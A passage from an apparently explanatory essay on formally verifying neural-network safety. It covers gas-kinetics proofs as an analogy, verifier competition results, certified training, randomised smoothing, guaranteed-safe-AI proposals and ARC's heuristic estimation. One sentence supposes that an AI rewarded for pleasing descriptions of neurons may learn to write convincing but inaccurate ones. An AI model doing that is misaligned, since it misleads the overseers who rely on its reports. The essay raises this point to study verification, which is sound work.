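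Each ball's starting position and velocity are drawn independently from the same smooth distribution, except that balls cannot overlap. Lanford proved that the density of the gas then follows the Boltzmann equation, with probability approaching 1 in the limit.

Independence lasts because two balls about to collide probably have separate histories. A ball's history includes the balls it has hit, the balls those had hit earlier, and so on. If no ball appears in both histories, the two balls are still unrelated, because all the balls started out unrelated. The histories can overlap only if some ball meets another that earlier collisions already connect it to, which mathematicians call a recollision. A recollision requires a ball to hit a particular target of width ε, which becomes very unlikely as ε shrinks.

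The theorem holds only for a small fraction of the average time between a ball's collisions, which in the air of a room is about a billionth of a second or less. The proof adds up the contributions of all possible collision histories. Its bound for histories with n collisions grows like (Ct)ⁿ, where C is a constant and t is the time, so the proof works only for t below 1/C, where the sum of the bounds is finite.

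This bound ignores the minus sign in the Boltzmann equation. In a gas at equilibrium, the collisions that add molecules of a given velocity exactly balance those that remove them, but the bound adds the two, much as interval arithmetic does with positive and negative weights. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares this, with some exaggeration, to solving df/dt = f². If f starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

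Longer times are also harder for a physical reason. Simulations and informal arguments suggest that after about one collision per ball, the groups of balls linked by collisions become enormous. A proof can then no longer treat the gas as many small, separate groups.

For decades mathematicians got past Lanford's limit only in special cases, one of which is close to ARC's example. In 2016 Bodineau, Gallagher and Saint-Raymond proved that a single marked ball in a gas otherwise at equilibrium moves at random, as in Brownian motion, in a suitable dilute limit. This is a reasonable model of how a trace of scent spreads through still air.

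### How the proof reaches longer times

*Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2024) removed the restriction to short times. Its theorem holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a solution that stays bounded and has few very fast molecules. It requires a random start like Lanford's and the same dilute limit. Under these conditions, the joint distribution of any s balls differs from that of s independent balls by at most ε^θ in total, where θ is a positive constant and s can be as large as log(1/ε).

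The proof divides time into short slices. At the end of each slice, it splits the joint distribution of several balls into an unrelated part and a correction. For two balls,

f₂(1, 2) = f(1)f(2) + E(1, 2),

where E measures how strongly they are correlated. The obvious plan would be to show that E is small after one slice and use this to show that it is small after the next.

Deng and colleagues explain why that plan cannot work. Reversing all the velocities after the first slice does not change the size of E. If a small E were enough to prove that the gas keeps following the Boltzmann equation during the second slice, the same proof would show that the reversed gas keeps spreading. But the reversed gas returns to its starting state, so the size of the correlations, however it is measured, is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

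The proof therefore also tracks which collisions produced each correlation. It replaces the unrelated part with the solution of the Boltzmann equation and follows only the correlated balls further back in time. This avoids the sum that limited Lanford's proof, because the unrelated part made that sum diverge.

In the last step, the proof adds up the sizes of the contributions from all the collision histories that could produce a correlation, as if none of them cancelled. Each extra recollision multiplies the number of possible histories by at most a power of log(1/ε), but it also multiplies the bound on each history's contribution by ε^υ, for some fixed υ above 0. As ε shrinks, ε^υ falls much faster than any power of log(1/ε) grows, so the total goes to zero. This kind of worst-case sum ruins bounds for neural networks, but it works here because each extra recollision shrinks the bound on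 a history's contribution by more than it increases the number of histories.

The paper is about 190 pages long, and most of the work goes into obtaining a small factor for nearly every recollision. This is difficult because one unlikely collision can make several more almost inevitable, for example when three balls are trapped close together. The proof limits the number of recollisions within each group of linked balls in a time slice and handles the exceptions separately. It then uses an algorithm to cut each history into pieces of one or two collisions. The order of the cuts matters because a poor choice can hide most of the coincidences.

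The exceptions rely on a 1998 theorem that a fixed number of balls in open space can collide only a limited number of times before they fly apart. There is no such limit in a closed space. In *Hilbert's sixth problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) found another algorithm for a box in which a ball that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. They also derived standard equations of fluid motion from the colliding balls, a goal David Hilbert set in 1900. Spektrum's *Fields-Medaille 2026* reports that Deng received the Fields Medal for work on this problem.

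### Does the theorem cover a real room?

The periodic box is the closest of these models to a room. If the gas starts near equilibrium, say slightly denser on one side, the Boltzmann equation has a smooth solution for all time and the gas evens out. If it starts entirely in one half, the theorem applies only as long as a smooth solution exists. Mathematicians have proved only for particular settings that such solutions last.

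The theorem also needs extremely small balls. Deng and colleagues require

α × A × t ≪ √(log log(1/ε)),

where α = Nε² is the collision rate, A bounds the density, t is the time, and each factor counts as at least 1. For air in a three-metre room, measuring lengths in room widths, ε is about 10⁻¹⁰ and the right side is about 1.8. But α is about 7 million. Leaving aside an unspecified constant, log(1/ε) would have to exceed e raised to the power 45 trillion. So the theorem gives no guarantee about the air in any actual room, although it settles what happens in the limit.

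ARC asked only for a formal model, so its example is weaker than it looked in June 2024. The proof shows that mathematicians can sometimes rule out harmful correlations among an unlimited number of interacting parts without assuming at every step that there are none.

### What was still missing in 2026

Mathematicians still can't do the same for ordinary liquids or dense gases. In the dilute limit, the balls fill a vanishing share of the space, whereas molecules in a liquid are always close to their neighbours and keep colliding with the same ones. Bodineau and colleagues write that deriving fluid equations directly at ordinary densities is "far from being understood". Full proofs exist only for models that add randomness to the motion itself.

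They also count forces with unlimited range as an open problem. Real molecules affect each other slightly even at a distance, so each one is weakly deflected a huge number of times. The gains and losses in the corresponding Boltzmann equation are both infinite and only their difference is well defined, so a proof would have to use the cancellation between them from the start.

Heat conduction is another gap. Fourier's law states that heat flows in proportion to the temperature gradient:

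J = −κ∇T,

where J is the heat flow and κ is the material's conductivity. If a metal bar is twice as long but its ends have the same temperatures as before, half as much heat flows through it. Experiments confirm the law for many materials, yet *A review on the kinetic theory of oscillator chains* (2026) calls deriving it from the motion of particles "one of the major open challenges in mathematical physics".

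The usual test case for Fourier's law is a chain of n particles joined by springs, with a hot end and a cold end. The law holds if the chain's conductivity approaches a finite value as n grows. It fails if the springs are perfectly regular, because vibrations then travel through the chain without resistance. According to *Mathematical analysis and numerical methods for the computation of transport coefficients in molecular dynamics* (2026), it is still unsettled whether the law holds in one dimension. Chains obey it only when something breaks the conservation of momentum, such as random noise or forces that hold each particle near its place.

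*Heat equation from a deterministic dynamics* (Canestrari, Liverani and Olla, 2026) replaces the random noise in models of this kind with an external chaotic force. This is progress towards Fourier's law, but the hard part is to show that the interactions between the particles in the chain produce the chaos themselves.

### Systems whose fate no algorithm can predict

Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved in *Undecidability in quantum thermalization* (2021) that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum system, whether it reaches thermal equilibrium. This is true even for a chain of identical sites that interact only with their neighbours and start in a simple, fixed state.

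Their proof resembles Conway's treatment of Collatz-like rules. They designed interactions that make the chain simulate a computer running a program, so whether the chain reaches equilibrium depends on whether the program stops. *More on Intractability of Thermalization* (2025) extends this result to starting states in which the sites are almost independent and identically distributed. Assuming independence at the start is therefore not enough for a general proof, because the laws of motion can create structure later.

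The undecidability theorem applies to chains of unlimited length. For a finite system, a computer could in principle work out the answer, but *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems* (2025) shows that doing so is intractable in general, even for a quantum computer.

Proofs about particular systems are still possible. *Nature abhors a vacuum* (2023) proves that a quantum gas spreads along a chain from a random starting state in which all the particles are in one half. At nearly all sufficiently late times, a measurement of any large stretch of the chain will almost certainly find close to the expected share of particles. The particles in this model do not interact, which makes the proof much easier. Still, the result is almost exactly ARC's example, and the paper appeared eight months before ARC called such proofs out of reach.

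### Why a trained network is harder than a gas

If a gas is compared to a neural network, the laws of motion correspond to the weights and the starting state corresponds to the input. The gas theorems are then like guarantees about an average over inputs, because they show that the gas spreads from nearly all starting states drawn from a known distribution. Loschmidt's reversal shows that the gas does not spread from some starting states. Showing that such exceptions are rare is not enough to prove a guarantee over all inputs.

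Even a guarantee about an average is easier to prove for a dilute gas than for a large neural network. All the balls obey the same short rule, whereas the network has billions of different weights. The balls also start out almost independent, while the parts of a network's input, such as neighbouring pixels in a photograph or words in a sentence, are closely related.

The gas proof depends above all on recollisions being rare. In a fully connected network, all the neurons in a layer receive inputs from the same neurons in the previous layer, so their histories overlap after a single step. A trained network of fixed size has no factor like ε^υ that makes each additional overlap less important. In this respect a network is more like a liquid, for which there is still no corresponding proof.

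A prover also can't treat the weights as typical random draws, because training has selected them and can line up the layers. Ordinary checks might reveal little about such a selection, just as the reversed gas looks normal in its density, temperature and individual speeds. Nobody expects a room's air to arrange 10²⁶ velocities that precisely by chance, but the same reasoning can't rule out a precise arrangement of weights that were set by training.

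## Could better tools, simpler networks or AI provers make proof workable?

We can't rule out a harmful arrangement of weights by calling it too improbable, but verification software can search systematically for its effects. This software has improved a great deal since 2017. Some researchers instead train networks that are easier to verify, or prove something about a simpler system around the network. In 2026, AI systems were settling famous conjectures, which raised the question of whether they could also find proofs about neural networks.

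### Logic puzzles inside a network

Exact verification means determining whether any input within stated limits produces a forbidden output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved this problem NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone given such an input can confirm it by running the network once, but a method that always solved the problem quickly would imply that P = NP.

A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. A logical condition such as "A or B or not C" fails only when A and B are false and C is true. If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. For a long list of such conditions, a network can have one neuron per condition and output 1 minus the sum of these neurons. The output is 1 exactly when every condition holds. (A second output measures how far the inputs are from 0 and 1, so that the property can exclude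 values such as 0.5.) Proving that the first output always stays below 1 therefore means proving that no choice of true and false satisfies the whole list, even though the network needs only one hidden layer.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and practical ones can be much easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs that includes 100 networks built this way, with up to 100 variables. Four programs gave the right answer for all 100 networks, although the time limit averaged less than two minutes per network. Trying every combination of 100 variables would mean checking about 10³⁰ cases.

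### Straight lines and separate cases

Modern verifiers improve on interval arithmetic by keeping some of the relations between neurons. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Specialists call this a linear relaxation because the three straight lines form a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. Since z is a weighted sum of earlier neurons, the software can trace each limit back to the network's inputs. Terms that depend on the same input then cancel before the software looks for the highest and lowest values.

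This solves the earlier example of a network whose output is always 1 but whose interval bound runs from 0 to 4. Its input x is between −1 and 1, so g = ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1, and h = ReLU(x) lies between x and (x + 1)/2. So g − h lies between (x + 1)/2 and 1. Neither g − h nor 1 − g + h is ever negative, so the two ReLUs in the second layer never change their inputs. The output is therefore (g − h) + (1 − g + h), which is exactly 1.

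The method can still fail when a network computes the larger of two numbers, the task in the theorem of Baader and colleagues. A network can compute this as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y are between 0 and 1, the output is never more than 1. But x − y can be anything from −1 to 1, so the relaxation allows the ReLU to be as large as (x − y + 1)/2. At x = y = 1, this gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the network's output.

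Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that such losses are hard to avoid. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible bounds from relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. These bounds were only slightly better than those from much faster methods. A large gap remained between what could be proved with the relaxations and the smallest input changes that made the networks misclassify. Salman and colleagues called this a convex relaxation barrier.

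Verifiers get past the barrier by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the example, the software handles x ≥ y and x < y separately. The ReLU is on in the first case, so the output is x, and off in the second, so the output is y. Both are at most 1, which completes the proof. In a larger network, the software picks a neuron that could be on or off, computes new bounds for each case, sets aside the cases it has proved, and splits the rest again. It stops when no cases are left or when it finds an input that breaks the property.

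Given enough time, splitting the problem into cases always settles the question for a ReLU network. But if no case can be resolved early, each additional uncertain neuron doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more in the same time. The number of uncertain neurons therefore matters much more than the number of weights.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

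The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to tighten each bound, and adds constraints that link several neurons. In the main part of the competition it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. These are some of its results:

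| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each guarantee | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | One photograph with small changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Image network for 200 categories | 3.6 million | One picture with small changes | 177 of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One picture, each pixel changed by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
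| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 each | Stated ranges of five measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded region | 12 of 12 |

The collision-avoidance problems show how much the tools have improved. When Katz and colleagues first tried them, some took days and some never finished. Three programs have now solved all 186 within about two minutes each. These guarantees cover wide ranges of inputs, but the networks have only five inputs, so a computer can divide the input space into small pieces.

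VGG-16 is about ten thousand times larger, but few of its neurons can switch on or off when the input stays close to one photograph. Some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Proving all 18 is impressive, but the proofs don't cover any photograph outside the 18 neighbourhoods. Most problems in the competition are local in this way. The controller certificates are an exception because they must hold everywhere, but those networks are tiny, with at most six inputs.

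Transformers are harder to verify because their attention step multiplies activations together and turns scores into shares, so the software has to approximate several kinds of curve. For the competition, the designers cut the transformers down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. These simplified transformers classify only about 60% of pictures correctly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has more than a million times as many parameters as these models.

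A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but these problems are poor at exposing false claims of safety because the designers had already removed pictures for which they could find a counterexample. Elsewhere in the competition, the judges penalised ACT for ten incorrect or unsupported answers and α,β-CROWN once. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

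Verification methods for transformers are getting better. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents tighter bounds that verify many cases earlier methods could not, and the advantage over those methods grew with the depth of the network. Memory is another bottleneck, because the standard software keeps all of a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques for training large models to spread the weights and coefficients over several processors. This allows larger networks to be verified but does not tighten the bounds.

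*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reached the largest models, two language models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Its guarantees cover small changes to the numbers that represent the words of one text. By the paper's calibration, the largest of the usual changes is about 7% as big as swapping a word for its nearest neighbour, so the guarantees cover no other text that a user could type. For the larger model, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per text, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable. Beyond the first layer, the certificates rely on an error estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not strict proofs.

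A survey in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the main formal methods still work only for small networks, but predicts that people will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That is plausible for narrow properties near one input, but much less plausible for guarantees over all inputs.

### Training for a proof

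A guarantee is easier to prove if the prover can choose the network, much as a mathematician can choose a graph whose rank is known. Certified training uses this freedom. At each step, a program computes an upper bound on the network's error over a neighbourhood of each training picture, and training adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Training on the bound alone restricts the network too much, so current methods combine it with the error on the most harmful changes that a quick search can find.

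Ladner and colleagues give results for four such networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of 10,000 test photographs that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the classification. The last column shows how often α,β-CROWN reached no result within 1,000 seconds.

| Permitted change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
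|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way exceed 95% accuracy on these photographs. Training for a guarantee against changes of 8/255, which people can barely see, therefore lowers accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, and the guarantee still holds for only about a third of the pictures.

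At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified accuracy. If every undecided picture were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though no one can prove it. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the designer of this test that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training.

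Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network at all. In the version that Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, a program adds random noise to a picture many times and returns the network's most frequent answer. Suppose the noise in each pixel value has a standard deviation of σ, and the network gives the leading answer with probability p, which is more than a half. The most frequent answer then stays the same for every change to the picture whose length is less than

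r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is about 0.58. The theorem holds for any network, however large, because a small change to the picture only slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies. The formula comes from the worst case, in which the noisy copies with the leading answer all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

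Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which gave a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with up to one chance in a thousand that a certificate is wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they certified 49% of the pictures for changes of length 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over all the pixels, shifts each one by about a third of one shade of grey. Their classifier was 67% accurate on unchanged pictures, compared with 76% for an ordinary network of the same design.

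Smoothing shows that size alone doesn't rule out a guarantee. ARC's error terms never arise, because the proof is about the averaging and treats the network as a black box. But for the same reason, the guarantee can't extend beyond the range of the noise. It also gives no reason to think that the most frequent answer is right or harmless.

### Fewer connections, or tidier ones

Certified training tightens the bounds but does not necessarily make the network easier to understand. Researchers train sparse networks for that purpose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all the weights forced to zero. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality.

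Removing weights should also help a prover. In the earlier example, 999 small weights of 0.01 made it impossible to prove that a curve detector always fires. If training had left only ten of them, they could lower the total from 1.0 to 0.9 at worst, so the proof would be immediate.

Gao and colleagues did not derive guarantees of this kind. They checked their circuits by setting the other parts of the network to average values, which is an ordinary test that doesn't cover the worst case. They also estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Few developers would accept that for a general-purpose chatbot, though some might for a small component whose failure would do serious harm.

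Another option is to start with an ordinary network and retrain it to match someone's explanation of it. Gross described two steps to Filan. The first is to suppress activity that does nothing useful, so that the prover no longer has to bound it. In March 2025 Gross was advising projects on this step. The second is to prove that activity that matters for some other task interferes only slightly with the one in question, since setting that activity to zero would damage the other task.

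Proof is difficult because the directions a network uses for different tasks overlap slightly, as random directions do. Showing that no two of a million directions overlap much means checking about 500 billion pairs. If the directions instead followed a systematic rule, a short calculation could bound all the overlaps at once. Gross suggests replacing the network's accidental arrangement with a systematic one, and hopes that similar replacements exist for other things that merely happen to work on average.

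Gross thinks this has a chance in high-stakes uses where people would accept the drawbacks of changing the model. For models as companies now deploy them, Gross said "I don't think that's going to happen", except for proofs that are almost brute force. Gross, a leading researcher on compact proofs, therefore largely agrees with ARC about ordinary networks. They still disagree about whether anyone can train a provable network that is also good enough to use.

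### Leaving the network out of the proof

A system can sometimes be proved safe without proving anything about its neural network. Suppose a network drives a car, and a simple program brakes whenever the car gets too close to an obstacle. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. If the program takes up to a tenth of a second to react, the car travels up to 2 metres more. So if the program starts reacting when a stationary obstacle is at least 27 metres ahead, the car stops in time whatever the network outputs. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't involve the network's weights.

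In May 2024, a month before ARC published its argument, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proposal allows for degrees of assurance, including an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme on the idea, for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

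The braking guarantee fails if the road is icy or the distance measurement is wrong, and in many cars that measurement comes from another neural network. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes the broader objection that a proof applies to a model of the world and not to the world itself. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, he thinks nobody has an accurate enough model or could measure the starting conditions well enough to use one. This objection is independent of ARC's and would apply even if the verifier worked perfectly.

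The proposal leaves open whether the proofs should be about the AI itself or about what it produces. Gross strongly prefers proofs about what it produces. An AI could write an ordinary program for a critical task and a proof that the program is correct, and people would deploy only the program. They would not need to know anything about the AI, because a proof checker can check a proof even if its source is untrusted. Programmers have verified important software this way for years. Gross worked on the team that verified encryption code behind secure web connections.

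Proving even a narrow property can rule out many kinds of flaws. Gross gives the example of a web browser that never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. An intruder who could run arbitrary code in the browser could also make it print, so proving this property rules out every flaw that would give an intruder that much control.

Such proofs are long. Gross estimates that verifying one line of code traditionally takes 10 to 100 lines of proof, so the 30 million lines of the Linux operating system would need between 300 million and 3 billion. A proof of that length is no longer absurd, since the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis has more than 17 million lines and took about a day to check. At that speed, checking the Linux proof would take between 17 days and six months. It could take much longer, because checking time often grows faster than the length of the code.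 In one case from Gross's doctoral work, the estimated checking time was 4,000 millennia, which Gross blames mostly on inefficient proof software.

This approach fits tasks that an ordinary program can do. Filan noted that many critical jobs, such as flying planes and controlling air traffic, still need people because nobody has written a program that does them equally well. Gross hoped that future systems might both do such tasks and explain why their method works, but offered no result showing this. A chatbot's medical advice is harder still, because nobody has a formal definition of good advice.

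By 2026 there were small-scale working examples of verified checkers. The competition includes two small networks that classify sentences, one recognising people asking whether they are talking to a robot and the other recognising medical questions. Their designers suggest using such networks as filters for larger language systems. The task was to prove, for each of 1,080 sentences, that the filter also recognises a whole range of similar inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled every case, but it proved the property in only 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662.

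A filter like this depends on a large language model to turn each sentence into the filter's 30 input numbers. The proof covers the filter, which has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, but not the large model. If the large model turns an unusual medical question into numbers outside the verified range, the guarantee doesn't apply. Moving the proof to a simpler component therefore helps only if that component can detect danger without relying on an unverified network.

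### Finding a proof and having one to find

AI systems have already changed how people build verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was largely the work of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, directed by two researchers at Stony Brook University over two months. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which a large team had developed over many years. The judges found no incorrect answers in the main part of the competition. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, so its success shows that AI can quickly reproduce the state of the art in this field, but not that it can remove the obstacles that limit all the programs.

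ARC's argument is mainly about the length of proofs, which determines how much work it takes to check them. A stronger prover can find proofs with less work, but it can't shorten the shortest proof, because that length depends only on the network, the claim and the rules of the proof system. If the shortest proof that a model is safe takes 10⁴⁰ steps to check, even a perfect prover could not produce one that anyone could use.

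Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some true safety claims have no short proof. If a network can fail, an input on which it fails is a short proof of that. Proving that it never fails corresponds to proving that a list of logical conditions has no solution. If every true claim of this kind had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the network, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ. If they do, then in any fixed proof system, the shortest safety proofs for some ReLU networks grow faster than any polynomial in network size, and a better prover cannot find shorter ones.

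This argument doesn't show whether trained networks are among the bad cases. A language model might have a safety proof that is long by human standards but short for a computer. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer who uses that much computation for training might accept a proof that takes as much to check. ARC's reasoning about large networks therefore depends on its account of how error terms accumulate, not on a theorem about proof length.

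Each network also needs its own proof, whereas a famous conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis has to be proved only once. Developers release new models every few months and adjust them in between, and any change to the weights can make an old proof invalid. The general reasoning can carry over between networks that have learned the same method, as it did for the 151 copies of the small transformer, but it failed for many of the permutation networks, which had learned a different method.

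AI provers could automate the repeated work, including the search for a new explanation each time. The best reply to ARC is that they might also discover structure that people have missed, and so find short proofs where none seemed to exist. This has some support. In 2026, AI systems found unexpected structure in problems that experts had studied for decades, and in Gross's experience, a proof that is hard to shorten is a sign that something has not been understood.

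Proofs would also give such a search a reliable measure of success. When OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in an older model, it was hard to tell how far to trust them. A system rewarded for descriptions that people like may learn to write convincing ones, whether or not they are accurate. If it has to produce a proof instead, a simple program can check the proof and measure its length and the tightness of its bound. However much effort an AI put into improving its score, it could succeed only by finding real structure. People might still have trouble understanding the result, but they would know that a short explanation exists.

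The search itself may be very hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the problem of finding a small circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour when all other neurons are removed. Deciding whether a circuit below a given size exists is NP-hard even for a single input, and many versions that cover all inputs are harder still. Making the network shallow does not remove the difficulty in general. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee even an approximate answer to many of these problems.

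Like the theorem of Katz and colleagues, these results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out good methods for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues also identified easier questions that are still useful. For example, instead of the smallest circuit, one can look for a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't work without. A circuit with no neurons fails and the whole network succeeds, so if one adds neurons one at a time in a fixed order, at some point a single neuron turns failure into success. A binary search finds such a point among a thousand neurons in about ten tests. However, the resulting circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing, and a compact proof would have to deal with them.

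Even a perfect prover could use only the structure that a network has. The Riemann hypothesis is about the whole numbers, which follow from a few short rules, and a proof could exploit their structure. A network's weights come from a training program and an enormous amount of data. Some regularities in the data become structure in the weights, which a prover may be able to use. But if the rest of the weights cancel only by coincidence, as the errors in the clock-addition network may do, there is no underlying reason for the cancellation that a prover could find.

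## Can a lack of structure be assumed instead of proved?

If a network's weights cancel only by coincidence, there may be no short proof of the cancellation, but people can still estimate it. In the earlier example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the 999 small contributions totaled −5 in the worst case, but someone who assumes they are unrelated expects a total within about 0.2 of zero. ARC proposes to rely on such estimates. An estimator would start by presuming that the parts of a network are unrelated, then adjust for each relation that someone points out. ARC accepts that an unnoticed relation could overturn the result.

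### Presuming independence

The idea comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, their rule is to estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

Twin primes illustrate how a lack of structure can be assumed. A number near N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If we assume that x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with a probability of about 1/(ln N)². Near 10,000 that is roughly one in a hundred, so there should be about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100.

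The two events are related, so the estimate needs correcting. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. If the events were independent, 3 would divide neither number in 4/9 of cases, but the true share is 1/3, so the estimate has to shrink by a quarter. The correction for 5 multiplies it by 15/16. Correcting for all primes raises the original estimate by about 32%. Below 100 million, the uncorrected estimate is about 334,000 pairs and the corrected one is 440,368. The actual number is 440,312.

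The same reasoning can also give false conclusions. Applied to x and x + 1, it predicts with probability 1 that both are prime for infinitely many x. But one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues explain that the probability covers only the uncertainty due to chance, and not the possibility that someone has missed a relation, so a conclusion with probability 1 can still be false.

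Christiano and colleagues want a counterpart to a proof checker, a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and any set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. They list six properties that it should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
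- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate is never negative, whatever other arguments there are.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. An obvious candidate is the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The best bounds on AB are then 0 and 1, so its midpoint estimate is 1/2, and the same is true of A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal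 0. A sensible estimator would give 1/4 for each.

They also don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. Take the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before any of them are calculated, the best guess for their sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating the first digit, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5, further from the true sum of 78. A partial explanation of a network could mislead in the same way, for example by including an influence but not the one that cancels it.

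### Counting the surprise

Proofs can be judged by their length and tightness, and estimates need a similar measure of how good an explanation is. ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures an explanation's total surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total surprise is the explanation's length in bits plus the surprise that remains once someone knows the explanation.

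ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The same inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
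| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin toss, so 256 TRUEs take 256 bits to describe. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is true three quarters of the time, so the outputs then take 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits.

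The next pattern concerns 15 pairs of matching positions in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one position in each pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers both or neither do. This makes the halves tend to disagree. If the AND and OR gates are random, the tendency weakens by half at each layer, and the two values that reach the final gate have a correlation of only −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. The pattern uses 15 bits and saves slightly more than 15, so by itself it hardly improves the explanation.

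It becomes valuable once someone notices that every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and every OR matches an AND. Noting this pattern takes seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. Since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom half is the opposite of the top, so one of them is always true and no surprise remains.

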